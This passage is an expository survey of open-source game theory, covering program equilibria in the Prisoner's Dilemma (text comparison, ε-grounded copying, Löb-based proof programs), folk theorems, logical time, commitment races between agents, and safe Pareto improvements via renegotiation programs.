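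Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, apply the requirement to a whole collection of programs. A collection is "mutually halting" if every program in it finishes against every program in it, including itself. AlwaysCooperate and AlwaysDefect form such a collection, but adding Copy means it is no longer mutually halting. The paper's collection includes TitForTatBot, which chooses its move by running its opponent on AlwaysCooperate. Two TitForTatBots stop quickly and cooperate. However, this test only shows how the opponent treats AlwaysCooperate, which may not be how it treats TitForTatBot. Another program in the collection, OBot, cooperates with AlwaysCooperate but defects against TitForTatBot. TitForTatBot would therefore cooperate with OBot, and OBot would get 4 with the payoffs used here.

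Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined if the programs don't finish, and look for the best reply only among programs that do. Under that definition alone, a player could use endless loops to rule out the other player's alternatives. Suppose Player 2 submits a program that defects against AlwaysCooperate and runs forever against anything else. It finishes only against AlwaysCooperate, so AlwaysCooperate counts as Player 1's best reply, even though Player 1 gets 0. Player 2 gets 4 and can't do better, so the pair would count as an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues therefore restrict the more general programs they consider, so that players can't strategically submit programs that run forever.

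A time limit needs no restriction on what players may write. The computer doesn't have to work out whether a program would run forever, because it treats slow programs and endless ones alike. Duclaux and colleagues instead use an evaluator that runs programs on a limited supply of "fuel", and a program plays an action if some amount of fuel is enough to produce it. Adding more fuel never changes an answer already reached. A slow program therefore still plays its action, while two Copies play nothing, however much fuel they get.

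The effect of a limit also depends on where the computer applies it. If it stops the whole run, the default action replaces whatever the program would have returned. But suppose the computer allows 1,000 nested calls and makes the deepest one return the default. With two Copies, each call above it copies the action returned by the call below, so both programs play the default, whether that is to cooperate or to defect, regardless of the number of levels.

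The exact call limit matters for two copies of Opposite, because each level reverses the action it receives. If the default is to defect, both programs cooperate with a limit of 1,000 calls and defect with a limit of 1,001. There is no consistent answer, so the result depends on a technical setting unrelated to the game. For two Copies, a single definite action anywhere in the chain determines the result of every call above it. The ε-grounded copying program supplies that action by occasionally cooperating without running the other program.

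## How programs submitted simultaneously can still cooperate

Under simultaneous submission, AlwaysCooperate can't respond if the other player replaces Copy with AlwaysDefect, and two Copies never finish running. Cooperation without a leader therefore needs two programs that respond to each other and still finish. The simplest way to do this is for each program to compare its own text with the other's instead of running it.

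### Comparing texts

Tennenholtz proposed that both players submit this program:

```
SameText(other):
    if other is the text of SameText:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

If both players submit SameText, each program finds that the other's text matches its own and cooperates, so both players get 3. If Player 1 switches to any other program, Player 2's SameText defects, and Player 1 gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The same is true for Player 2, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

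Neither player has to go first, because each program contains a condition that the other player meets by submitting the same text. Unlike with CheckCopy, the players don't have to take different roles. The programs always finish, because neither runs the other.

The same method supports many other outcomes. A player's threat point is the payoff that the others can hold them down to, however well the player replies:

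vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of ( max over i's strategies of uᵢ )

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's threat point is 1, the payoff from mutual defection. Tennenholtz proved that a combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if it gives every player at least their threat point and the players could produce it by choosing actions, randomising independently if they like. Game theorists call results of this form folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games that circulated before anyone published it.

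The proof constructs one program for all the players to submit.

1. Choose the strategies that produce the desired payoffs, and write every player's part into the program.
2. For each player, work out how the others can hold that player to their threat point, and write this in as well.
3. When the program runs, it compares the other players' texts with its own. If they all match, it looks up which player it belongs to and plays that player's part.
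4. If one player's text is different, it plays its part in punishing that player.

A player who submits a different program gets at most their threat point, so nobody gains by switching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, no equilibrium can give a player less than 1, because submitting AlwaysDefect guarantees at least 1.

This method fails to produce cooperation unless the programs' texts match exactly. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave the example of a player who types an extra space. Another player might write "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", which has the same meaning but a different text. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that two such programs will also defect against each other if one is in C++ and the other in Python.

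If the texts don't match, each player gets 1, as in the ordinary game. If they match with probability m, each player gets 1 + 2m on average, which is never worse than mutual defection. But strangers who write their programs separately will almost never produce the same text, so they would have to agree on one beforehand.

### Commitments that refer to other commitments

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) studies a broader class of commitments, called devices, which can be programs, lawyers or newspaper advertisements. Suppose two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of selling prices fits both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

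Their solution is to let a device depend on which device the other player chose, but not on the action that device produces. Each shop's promise may then refer to the price printed in the other's advertisement. Both printed prices are $500, so both shops sell at $450. SameText follows this rule because it depends on the other program's text. Copy breaks it because it depends on the other program's action, which may depend on Copy's own.

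The rule doesn't require exact copies. In another of their examples, a divorcing couple's dispute has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, hire a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else, or go without a lawyer. With the payoffs used here, one spouse gets the following, depending on the other's choice.

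| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates without a lawyer | Other is aggressive without a lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Cooperate without a lawyer** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Be aggressive without a lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better if the other spouse also hires one. The two flexible lawyers can be quite different from each other. However, the example assumes that lawyers know each other's type, so players using programs like this would need a reliable way to tell which programs are flexible.

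Kalai and colleagues also prove a folk theorem that covers more outcomes than Tennenholtz's, because it lets the players coordinate their randomising. Suppose two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, both get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who fights would give each player 5 on average. If they randomise separately, the most they can both get is 3.125 on average, by each fighting with probability 5/8.

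They can toss this coin without a referee. Each player puts a 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope, and they agree that Player 1 will fight if the numbers match and Player 2 will fight if they don't. If either player picks at random, the result is a fair coin toss, whatever the other player does. The devices in the proof work similarly, and they punish if the players haven't named the same agreement.

This lottery depends on simultaneous submission. If Player 2 could read Player 1's number before choosing, Player 2 would always pick the other number and fight. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, though, the players don't need a joint lottery, because they can get the same average payoffs by randomising separately.

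### Copying with an occasional exit

Players don't have to agree on a text or a classification if their programs respond to what the other program does. Copy does this, but it loops when it plays against itself. Oesterheld solved this problem with the ε-grounded copying program, where ε is a small probability.

```
GroundedCopy(other):
    with probability ε: return Cooperate
    otherwise: return other(GroundedCopy)
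```

Suppose both players submit this program. Each call either stops, with probability ε, or makes one more call. There are at least n nested calls only if n calls in a row fail to stop, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs finish with probability 1. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of nested calls:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε

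If ε is 0.01, running one player's program takes 99 nested calls on average. The computer runs each player's program separately, so it makes about 198 nested calls in total. Only about one program run in 23,000 needs 1,000 or more.

The call that ends the chain returns Cooperate, and every call above it copies that answer. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even though each call has only a 1% chance of cooperating outright.

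To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with GroundedCopy with probability c. GroundedCopy cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)c, so the player who switched gets

3(ε + (1 − ε)c) + (1 − c) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)c

on average. If ε is at most 2/3, this is highest at c = 1, where it equals 3, so switching doesn't pay. This is the same one-third threshold as for a follower facing Copy, because cooperating with GroundedCopy raises the chance of receiving $3 by 1 − ε.

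A larger ε saves time, but it also makes GroundedCopy more generous to defectors.

| ε | Average nested calls | AlwaysDefect gets against GroundedCopy | GroundedCopy gets against AlwaysDefect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

Running time matters because some opponents have time limits. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* gives the example of BudgetBot, which copies its opponent but defects if it has no answer after one second. With a limit of 100 nested calls, two GroundedCopies reach the limit in 37% of runs if ε is 0.01, but in only about one run in 38,000 if ε is 0.1.

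Filan thought it wasteful for the programs to keep calling each other. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a sophisticated compiler could recognise the pattern and return Cooperate without making the calls.

A player facing GroundedCopy also has no reason to stay with it rather than switch to AlwaysCooperate, since both get 3 against it. If one player does switch to AlwaysCooperate, the other can gain by switching to AlwaysDefect. SameText doesn't have this problem, because switching away from it lowers a player's payoff by at least 2.

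Filan found it unfortunate that GroundedCopy cooperates with AlwaysCooperate instead of exploiting it. Oesterheld replied that a program that looks like AlwaysCooperate may be part of a test. He described a scheme in which a player draws a program at random from a list. AlwaysCooperate is at the bottom, and every other program cooperates only if the opponent would cooperate with the program just below it. Suppose each program is 1 − ε times as likely to be drawn as the one below it. An opponent who defects against one of them gains $1 if the player drew that program, but loses $3 if the player drew the next one up, which would then defect. Defecting gains nothing on average if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, that is, if ε is at most 2/3.

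### More players and shared random numbers

With three players, a program that simulates both opponents makes 2(1 − ε) new calls on average. If ε is small, new calls start faster than old ones finish. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the probability that the programs finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 1% if ε is 0.01.

Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating one opponent, chosen at random. In a three-player dilemma where each player either gives everyone 1, including themselves, or keeps 2, copying a randomly chosen opponent supports cooperation if ε is at most 1/3. This works because defecting punishes everybody, so nobody needs to know who defected first. The method fails if the punishment has to target whoever defected first, because a player who sees Ben defect in a simulation can't tell whether he started it or was punishing Anna.

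Cooper and colleagues prevent programs from simulating each other forever by choosing the depth of the simulation in advance. Each program receives a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Its step is the count of numbers before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004. Two numbers come before 0.004, so the program is at step 2. It runs all the players' programs, including its own, on the sequence without the first number, which puts them at step 1, and then again without the first two numbers, which puts them at step 0. A program at step 0 runs nothing and plays an opening move. Every simulated program is at an earlier step than the program that ran it, so the computation ends.

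If all the players' programs receive the same sequence, they simulate the same history, as if they had played the game repeatedly and watched each other. They can then all identify the same player as the first to defect. Cooper and colleagues prove that such programs can reach any average payoffs that the players could produce together, provided that each player gets more than their threat point.

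The players still have to coordinate on a source of random numbers and on ε. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still finish, but the proof no longer applies. The programs must also punish opponents who use private random numbers. And they have to store the results of their simulations, because if they repeat the same ones, the average running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs finish with probability 1.

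Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every outcome that text comparison can. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, they get 10 each. A defector gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, but at most two pirates can do this, and the first pirate has priority. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. No pirate's threat point is above 9, so programs that compare texts can get each pirate 10.

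Now suppose the programs rely on simulation and the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. It can use its random numbers so that each of the other programs notices with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise the first pirate gets 14 three times in four and 10 the rest of the time, which averages 13. The overall average is

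9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75

which is better than 10. Punishing by defecting doesn't work either, since it leaves the first pirate with about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on halting, no programs that learn about each other only through simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game.

The number of simulations can matter even with two players. In a trust game from the same paper, Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to Player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 can then return $4 (fair) or keep everything (greedy). If Player 1's program simulates Player 2's once and sends the money when the result is fair, a Player 2 program that is greedy with a small probability q has an expected payoff of (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is more than the $2 from always being fair. If Player 1's program requires fair results from two separate simulations, the expected payoff is (1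 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than $2. Two simulations don't cause a loop here, because Player 2's program is constant and runs no simulations.

These limits don't affect the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. A player's payoff is the sum of what they take and what they receive. For games with this additive structure, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared random numbers. They leave open exactly which outcomes simulation can reach in other games.

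### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. One version cooperates if it finds a proof that "if this program cooperates, so does the other one". When two copies meet, both halves of the statement describe the same program text run on the same input, so the proof is very short. If one copy has an extra space, the proof is a little longer but still easy.

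It is much less obvious what happens with this program:

```
Prover(other):
    if there is a proof that other(Prover) == Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Two Provers both cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other and one might expect them to find no proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them answered incorrectly at first. The programs cooperate because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem, which applies to proof systems that can express and prove statements about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

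Let P be the statement that Prover cooperates with Prover.

1. According to its code, Prover cooperates with Prover if there is a proof that it does. The system can verify this, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
2. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
3. Each Prover finds a proof of P and cooperates.

Löb's theorem is surprising because "if P is provable, then P is true" seems harmless for any P. But Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that everything it proves is true. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself.

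1. Construct a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true".
2. Suppose S is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with S itself, this gives a proof of P. The theorem assumes that if P is provable it is true, so P is true.
3. Step 2 derives the truth of P from the provability of S. This is exactly what S means, so the system has proved S.
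4. Since S is provable, step 2 shows that P is true. The system can carry out this whole argument, so it has a proof of P.

The same reasoning can lead to mutual defection. If two programs each defect when they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, both will find the proof and defect. Filan compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, so the programmer should choose the prophecy that leads to cooperation.

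*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) splits the equilibrium check into whether the two programs cooperate and whether a player could gain by switching. Löb's theorem shows that two Prover programs cooperate. A proof system that proves only true statements cannot prove that a defector cooperates. Prover therefore always defects against defectors, unlike GroundedCopy, and a player who switches to defecting gets a payoff of 1.

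As written, however, Prover may search forever if there is no proof. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to k characters, so it always finishes. It isn't obvious that Löb's theorem survives this change, since the proof might be too long to find. Critch proved a bounded version. Let p(k) be the statement that two Provers with limit k cooperate. Suppose the system can prove, for every k,

if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

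Then p(k) is true for every k above some threshold, if f grows fast enough. For an efficient proof system, f only has to grow faster than log k. Writing down k takes about log k characters, so a proof about programs with limit k can be much shorter than k. For two Provers, f(k) is k, so they cooperate if their limit is large enough.

Critch extended this to programs with different texts and different limits. Two such programs cooperate if each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other cooperates, and each searches longer proofs when its opponent's program is longer. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised bounded proof-based programs in the proof-checking software Lean.

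The drawback is the amount of computation the proof search takes. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ texts of 100 characters, so a practical program would need a better method than trying them all. Its opponent would also have to be simple enough for the program to prove things about it.

Like GroundedCopy, Prover has the weakness of cooperating with AlwaysCooperate. A variant called PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against AlwaysDefect. It therefore defects against AlwaysCooperate, and a player who drifts from PrudentBot to AlwaysCooperate gets 0. For this extra proof, PrudentBot has to assume that the ordinary proof system is consistent. Otherwise it couldn't rule out that a program like Prover finds a false proof that AlwaysDefect cooperates.

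### Whether different methods work together

Oesterheld showed that GroundedCopy and the proof-based programs can cooperate with each other. If these programs cooperated only with their own kind, players would still have to agree on a method before submitting.

1. If there is a proof that GroundedCopy cooperates, Prover cooperates.
2. If Prover cooperates, so does GroundedCopy, either outright or by copying.
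3. So if there is a proof that GroundedCopy cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate.

Prover and GroundedCopy don't loop, because Prover reasons about GroundedCopy without running it. Duclaux and colleagues point out that proof and simulation are closely related, since a successful simulation is a proof of what the simulated program does.

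SameText is not compatible with any of the others. The table shows the payoff of the player who submits the program on the left, with ε = 0.01.

| | SameText | GroundedCopy | Prover | PrudentBot | AlwaysCooperate | AlwaysDefect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SameText** | 3 | 1.03 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **GroundedCopy** | 0.99 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.99 |
| **Prover** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

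PrudentBot never does worse than Prover here, and Prover never does worse than GroundedCopy. But GroundedCopy is much easier to write and can deal with opponents that nobody can prove anything about.

PrudentBot's row depends on how often it requires an opponent to defect against AlwaysDefect. GroundedCopy sometimes cooperates with AlwaysDefect, so PrudentBot can cooperate with GroundedCopy only if it requires a high probability of defection rather than certainty. If PrudentBot requires 95%, it defects against a GroundedCopy with ε = 0.1, which defects against AlwaysDefect only 90% of the time. PrudentBot then gets 1.30 and GroundedCopy gets 0.90.

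### Many equilibria and the leader's choice

A leader can publish a program that gives the follower just over $1 and keeps nearly all the gains from cooperation. Under simultaneous submission, that division is only one of many possible equilibria. If Player 1 cooperates with probability a and Player 2 with probability b, their average payoffs are

Player 1: 3b + (1 − a)
Player 2: 3a + (1 − b)

Tennenholtz's folk theorem implies that a program equilibrium can produce any pair of payoffs from these formulas in which both players get at least 1. On a graph, these pairs fill a quadrilateral whose corners are listed in the first four rows of the table.

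| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |
| Always | Always | 3 | 3 |
| One third of the time | Always | 3.67 | 1 |
| Always | One third of the time | 1 | 3.67 |
| 60% of the time | Always | 3.40 | 1.80 |

If Player 1 is the leader, they choose a program that brings the outcome as close to the third row as they are willing to risk. If Player 2 is the leader, they do the same for the fourth row. When the players submit simultaneously, both of these outcomes are equilibria, as are the even split and mutual defection.

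The last row is an example Oesterheld gave in the interview. Both players submit the same program. If the two texts match, it cooperates 60% of the time as Player 1 and 100% of the time as Player 2. Otherwise, it defects. Player 2 might resent cooperating more often than Player 1, but submitting anything else would reduce Player 2's payoff from 1.80 to at most 1.

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however sophisticated the available programs are. More generally, Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises is also a program equilibrium, with each player submitting the corresponding constant program. A player who submits first can avoid mutual defection by publishing a better program, but a player who submits simultaneously cannot avoid it this way.

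Cooperation can also fail because the players want different terms. Suppose Player 1 submits the text for the 60% agreement and Player 2 submits one for an even split. The texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1, although both players would have preferred either agreement. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of different contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think the two are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but fairly likely to do so if they can talk first, even if nothing they say is binding. When one player submits first, they don't need to talk, because the follower can read the terms in the leader's published program, but the leader alone sets those terms.

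GroundedCopy offers some protection against unequal terms. No program can get more than 3 against it if ε is at most 2/3, so a player who expects to meet it has no reason to ask for more than an even split. But a player who expects AlwaysDefect has no reason to submit GroundedCopy, which would get 0.99 instead of 1.

Oesterheld told Filan that he has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems because many of the outcomes they allow are barely better than being punished by everyone, though game theorists often regard the theorems as good news. Filan added that having more equilibria makes the players less likely to settle on the same one. Oesterheld suggested that there might be fewer equilibria if the programs knew less about each other. He mentioned a model in which each program learns only how similar the other one is to itself and, under some conditions, only good equilibria remain.

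## Who counts as first when no clock fixes the order

A player can be the leader even if they submit last. Suppose Ben submits his program on Monday, and Anna submits hers on Tuesday without having seen his. Anna's company uses Copy in every game, and Ben knows this. He therefore submits AlwaysCooperate, and both get 3. Although Ben submitted first, he chose his program in response to Anna's, so Anna was the leader.

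If Anna could read Ben's program on Monday night and then submit any program she liked, she would answer AlwaysCooperate with AlwaysDefect. Ben would foresee this and defect. Anna counts as first only if Ben can predict her choice and her choice doesn't depend on his.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern game theory, dismissed priority in time as irrelevant and based the game tree on priority in information, according to *Order of Play in Strategically Equivalent Games in Extensive Form*. They reasoned that a player who knows about a move must come after it, but needn't know about every earlier move. Ben's case doesn't quite fit the first part of this rule, because he knew what Anna would submit before she submitted it. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (2020) defines leader and follower with "no explicit time arrow". The follower is the player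 whose decision may depend on the other's.

People don't always reason this way. *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play* (2025) tested whether the order of moves affects behaviour when the second player can't see what the first one did. In one game, the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a sum, both receive the lower one, and whoever named it gets a bonus at the other's expense. First movers named lower sums on average than second movers. In a game about trusting someone with money, the order made no significant difference.

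### Four relations between two decisions

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* classifies games by how two decisions depend on each other instead of by when they are made. There are four possibilities: neither decision depends on the other, only A depends on B, only B depends on A, or each depends on the other.

In a program game, each of the two players chooses a program, and each program chooses an action. The order of the players' choices can differ from the order of the programs' choices.

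| | Players' choices of program | Programs' actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Both submit constant programs at once** | Neither depends on the other | Neither depends on the other |
| **Leader submits Copy, follower replies with AlwaysCooperate** | Follower's depends on leader's | Leader's depends on follower's |
| **Both submit Copy at once** | Neither depends on the other | Each depends on the other, and neither program finishes |
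| **Both submit Prover at once** | Neither depends on the other | Each depends on the other, and both programs cooperate |

When a leader submits Copy, the follower's choice of program depends on the leader's choice, but Copy's move depends on the follower's program. Asking which side "responds" to the other can therefore be confusing.

A two-way relation is more than a Nash equilibrium. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is a best reply to the other's, but neither player uses the other's choice to make their own. Two Provers do use information about each other's output while working out their own.

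*In Strategic Time* suggests giving programs a separate prediction module, which would receive a ranked list of acceptable answers. The list is necessary because more than one answer may be consistent, as happens when two programs copy each other. The list helps less if the players rank the consistent answers differently.

### Chicken and logical time

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version in which a driver gets 0 for daring while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. We assume each gets −0.5 if both swerve.

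| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| **Player 1 dares** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does best to dare if the other swerves and to swerve if the other dares, so the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each dares with probability 1/19 and gets about −0.53 on average. A leader who visibly throws out their steering wheel gets 0 and leaves the follower with −1.

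Suppose one player submits AlwaysDare and the other submits a program that predicts its opponent's action and makes the best reply. The predicting program swerves and gets −1, doing worse than AlwaysDare because it has more information. Copy also predicts its opponent, which gives the opponent a reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but a reason to dare in Chicken.

In *Logical Time* (2018), decision theorist Abram Demski describes a trade-off between predicting another agent and moving before it. A chess player who imagines moving a bishop, sees that it would lose, and moves something else is "logically later" than the imagined game, because the real move depends on the imagined one. Similarly, an agent that predicts something is logically later than what it predicts. Two agents that predict each other are therefore competing to be later, although in Chicken they would do better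 to be earlier.

Macé and colleagues give an example in which the logical order of moves is the reverse of their order in time. A predictor moves first, and a driver called Alice sees its move before making her own. But the predictor can foresee her whole plan and makes the best reply to it, so Alice is the leader even though she acts last. If she plans to swerve when the predictor dares, it dares and she gets −1. If she plans to dare whatever happens, it swerves and she gets 0.

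Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and asks readers not to take it too seriously. One complication is that an early predictor can't be perfectly accurate about a later agent unless it runs the whole computation, so its prediction always has some chance of error. Another is that an agent can learn from versions of the same game in which both players have had less time to think. A single game then resembles a repeated one, and agents could play tit for tat in it. Cooper and colleagues designed programs that do something similar in an exact form by simulating earlier and earlier steps of a game.

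### Why agents might race to commit

If agents benefit from being logically earlier, they have a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, set out this problem in a five-step argument in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019).

1. Some agents choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists.
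2. A consequentialist will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect.
3. An agent that has committed itself can therefore extract concessions from a consequentialist that learns of the commitment before making its own.
4. So each agent wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, which may be before it has thought very carefully.
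5. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other may lock in commitments that clash, with disastrous results for everyone.

In this argument, a commitment counts as first for an agent if the agent already knows about it, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and defers to the commitments it knows about when it chooses.

Suppose a driver in Chicken can commit now, by throwing out the steering wheel, or wait and see. If the other driver has also committed, committing yields −10 and waiting yields −1. If the other driver is waiting, committing yields 0, and waiting leads to simultaneous play, worth −0.53. Committing is better only if the chance that the other driver has committed is below about 5.5%. If the payoff from a crash were −2 instead of −10, the threshold would be 40%.

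The prospect of a terrible collision is a reason not to race, provided that the drivers estimate the risk correctly. Kokotajlo worries about agents that commit before they can judge that risk correctly. He compares this to a game in which everyone would gain by waiting and learning more, but each player gains by stopping early.

Even agents that only want to resist bullying can end up in conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different definitions of fairness from bargaining theory. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing 100 units of water, and Ben can't use more than 60. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their shares, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most they could use, so Anna gets 62.5 and Ben gets 37.5. If each insists on the definition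 that gives them more, they demand 112.5 units in total, so each regards the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that software could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code, and might care less about its reputation than people do. He isn't certain the problem is a big one. The second step of his argument seems the most doubtful, since nobody gains by threatening an agent that is known not to give in.

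### Refusing unfair demands

Suppose two players are dividing 100 units, and Player 2 thinks an even split is fair. Player 2 could adopt a policy of accepting a demand for 60 only 80% of the time and otherwise letting the deal fail. Player 1 then gets 0.8 × 60 = 48 on average by demanding 60, less than the 50 from an even split. For any demand *d* above 50, an acceptance rate slightly below 50/*d* likewise leaves Player 1 worse off on average than an even split.

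If Player 2 follows this policy when faced with a demand for 60, it gets 0.8 × 40 = 32 on average, whereas giving in would get it 40. An agent that cares only about consequences from that point on would give in, so an agent that follows the policy is not a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense.

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk examines this policy in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). It solves the problem if nearly everyone adopts it and agrees on what is fair. Otherwise, it works only if Player 1 learns Player 2's policy and then makes the best reply to it. But Player 2 chose the policy without regard to Player 1's, to avoid exploitation, and Player 1 may do the same. If Player 1 expects most people to give in, they may commit to demanding 60 without first learning Player 2's policy. The refusal policy therefore ends the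 race to commit first only against players who learn the other's policy before committing. Against other players, the race continues, but it is now over policies for answering demands rather than over the demands themselves.

### Staying open to later reasons

Macé and colleagues consider agents that commit early but can still correct an oversight. They start with an "updateless" agent, which follows the plan that looked best at the outset and ignores later information that would weaken its bargaining position. Alice, for instance, plans to dare no matter what the predictor does.

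Suppose Alice then sees the predictor dare, and it first occurs to her now that some predictors are "crazy" and dare regardless of her plan. If she thinks she should have given this possibility a probability *c* from the start, always daring would have been worth −10*c* and swerving in this situation −1, so she should swerve if *c* is above one tenth. An open-minded Alice swerves in that case, because she would have planned to if she had thought of crazy predictors earlier. A closed-minded Alice dares and may crash.

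An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can dare to make her think of them. She then gets −1, although she would have got 0 against the same predictor by being closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always choose the plan it judges best after revising its views and also be fully protected from such manipulation, and they prefer choosing the best plan.

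Open-mindedness lets an agent correct commitments it made without considering an important possibility, but it doesn't settle who yields. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents who both avoid learning each other's demands are again playing simultaneous Chicken. And if one agent can influence which possibilities the other considers, they may instead compete to bring up a useful possibility first.

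### Agreeing on a fallback

A more modest aim is to make collisions less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting.

There are three slots, and the meeting takes place only if both assistants name the same one. Slot 1 is worth 3 to Player 1 and 1 to Player 2, Slot 2 is worth 1 to Player 1 and 3 to Player 2, and Slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

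If each program accepts only its player's favourite slot, the players don't meet and both get 0. The proposed remedy is a renegotiation program, which contains an ordinary program as its default.

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, run the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, carry it out. If they don't, play the default's part.

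With Slot 3 as the fallback for every mismatch, two insistent programs get 1 each instead of 0, which is as much as either would have got by giving in. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to secure the lowest payoff they could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

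A fallback can also encourage tougher demands. Without one, a player who insists gets 3 if the other gives in and 0 if the other also insists. The fallback raises that 0 to 1, so a player never does better by giving in, which brings at most 1. Both players may then insist and get 1 each, even though if one had given in, that player would still have got 1 and the other would have got 3. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) therefore proposes that a player's demands should be the same whether or not the other player takes part in the fallback. Others would need a way to verify this.

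The 2024 proof also assumes that both players submit at the same time. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't depend on this, but he hasn't settled what happens if one player can publish first and influence the other. The players must also name the same fallback, and they could disagree about that too. The race to make demands would continue, but losing control of it would do less harm.

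### When players choose their own timing

Economists study a simpler version of the problem, in which players choose whether to move early or late. The standard models come from *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1990). In the paper's game with observable delay, both players first choose a period to move in and announce it. They then play simultaneously if they chose the same period; otherwise, the player who chose the earlier period moves first.

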